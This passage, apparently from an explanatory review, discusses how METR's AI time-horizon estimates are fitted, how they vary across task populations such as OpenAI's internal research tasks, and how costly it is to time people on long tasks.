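Nguyen and Fithian also estimated the models' abilities without converting them to hours. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. The pseudo-true value of the straight-line fit may therefore be a good measure of ability even where it is a poor estimate of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

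### Longer tasks and other populations

A curve fitted to tasks of up to 30 hours gives little information about longer ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The update also includes open-ended work, on which results were weaker. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

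A time horizon is specific to a population of tasks. Kwa notes that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that it timed a small and biased sample of people. METR has acknowledged from the start that its tasks are contrived. Kwa grants that top engineers would be faster than the skilled professionals METR timed, and that different conventions for human times could change the horizons by more than a factor of 1.25.

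Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the estimated horizon depends heavily on the population of tasks. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded in October on an estimated 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The 50% horizon on these tasks is therefore a few hours at most. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites such data as evidence that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. The comparison is rough, because the human times are estimates and success varied by type of work, from 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training runs to 25% on those that involved writing code to serve models. Still, adding more tasks of METR's kind would not close the gap, because it would only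 make the estimate for METR's population more precise.

Getting better measurements of how long people take on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of their work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.
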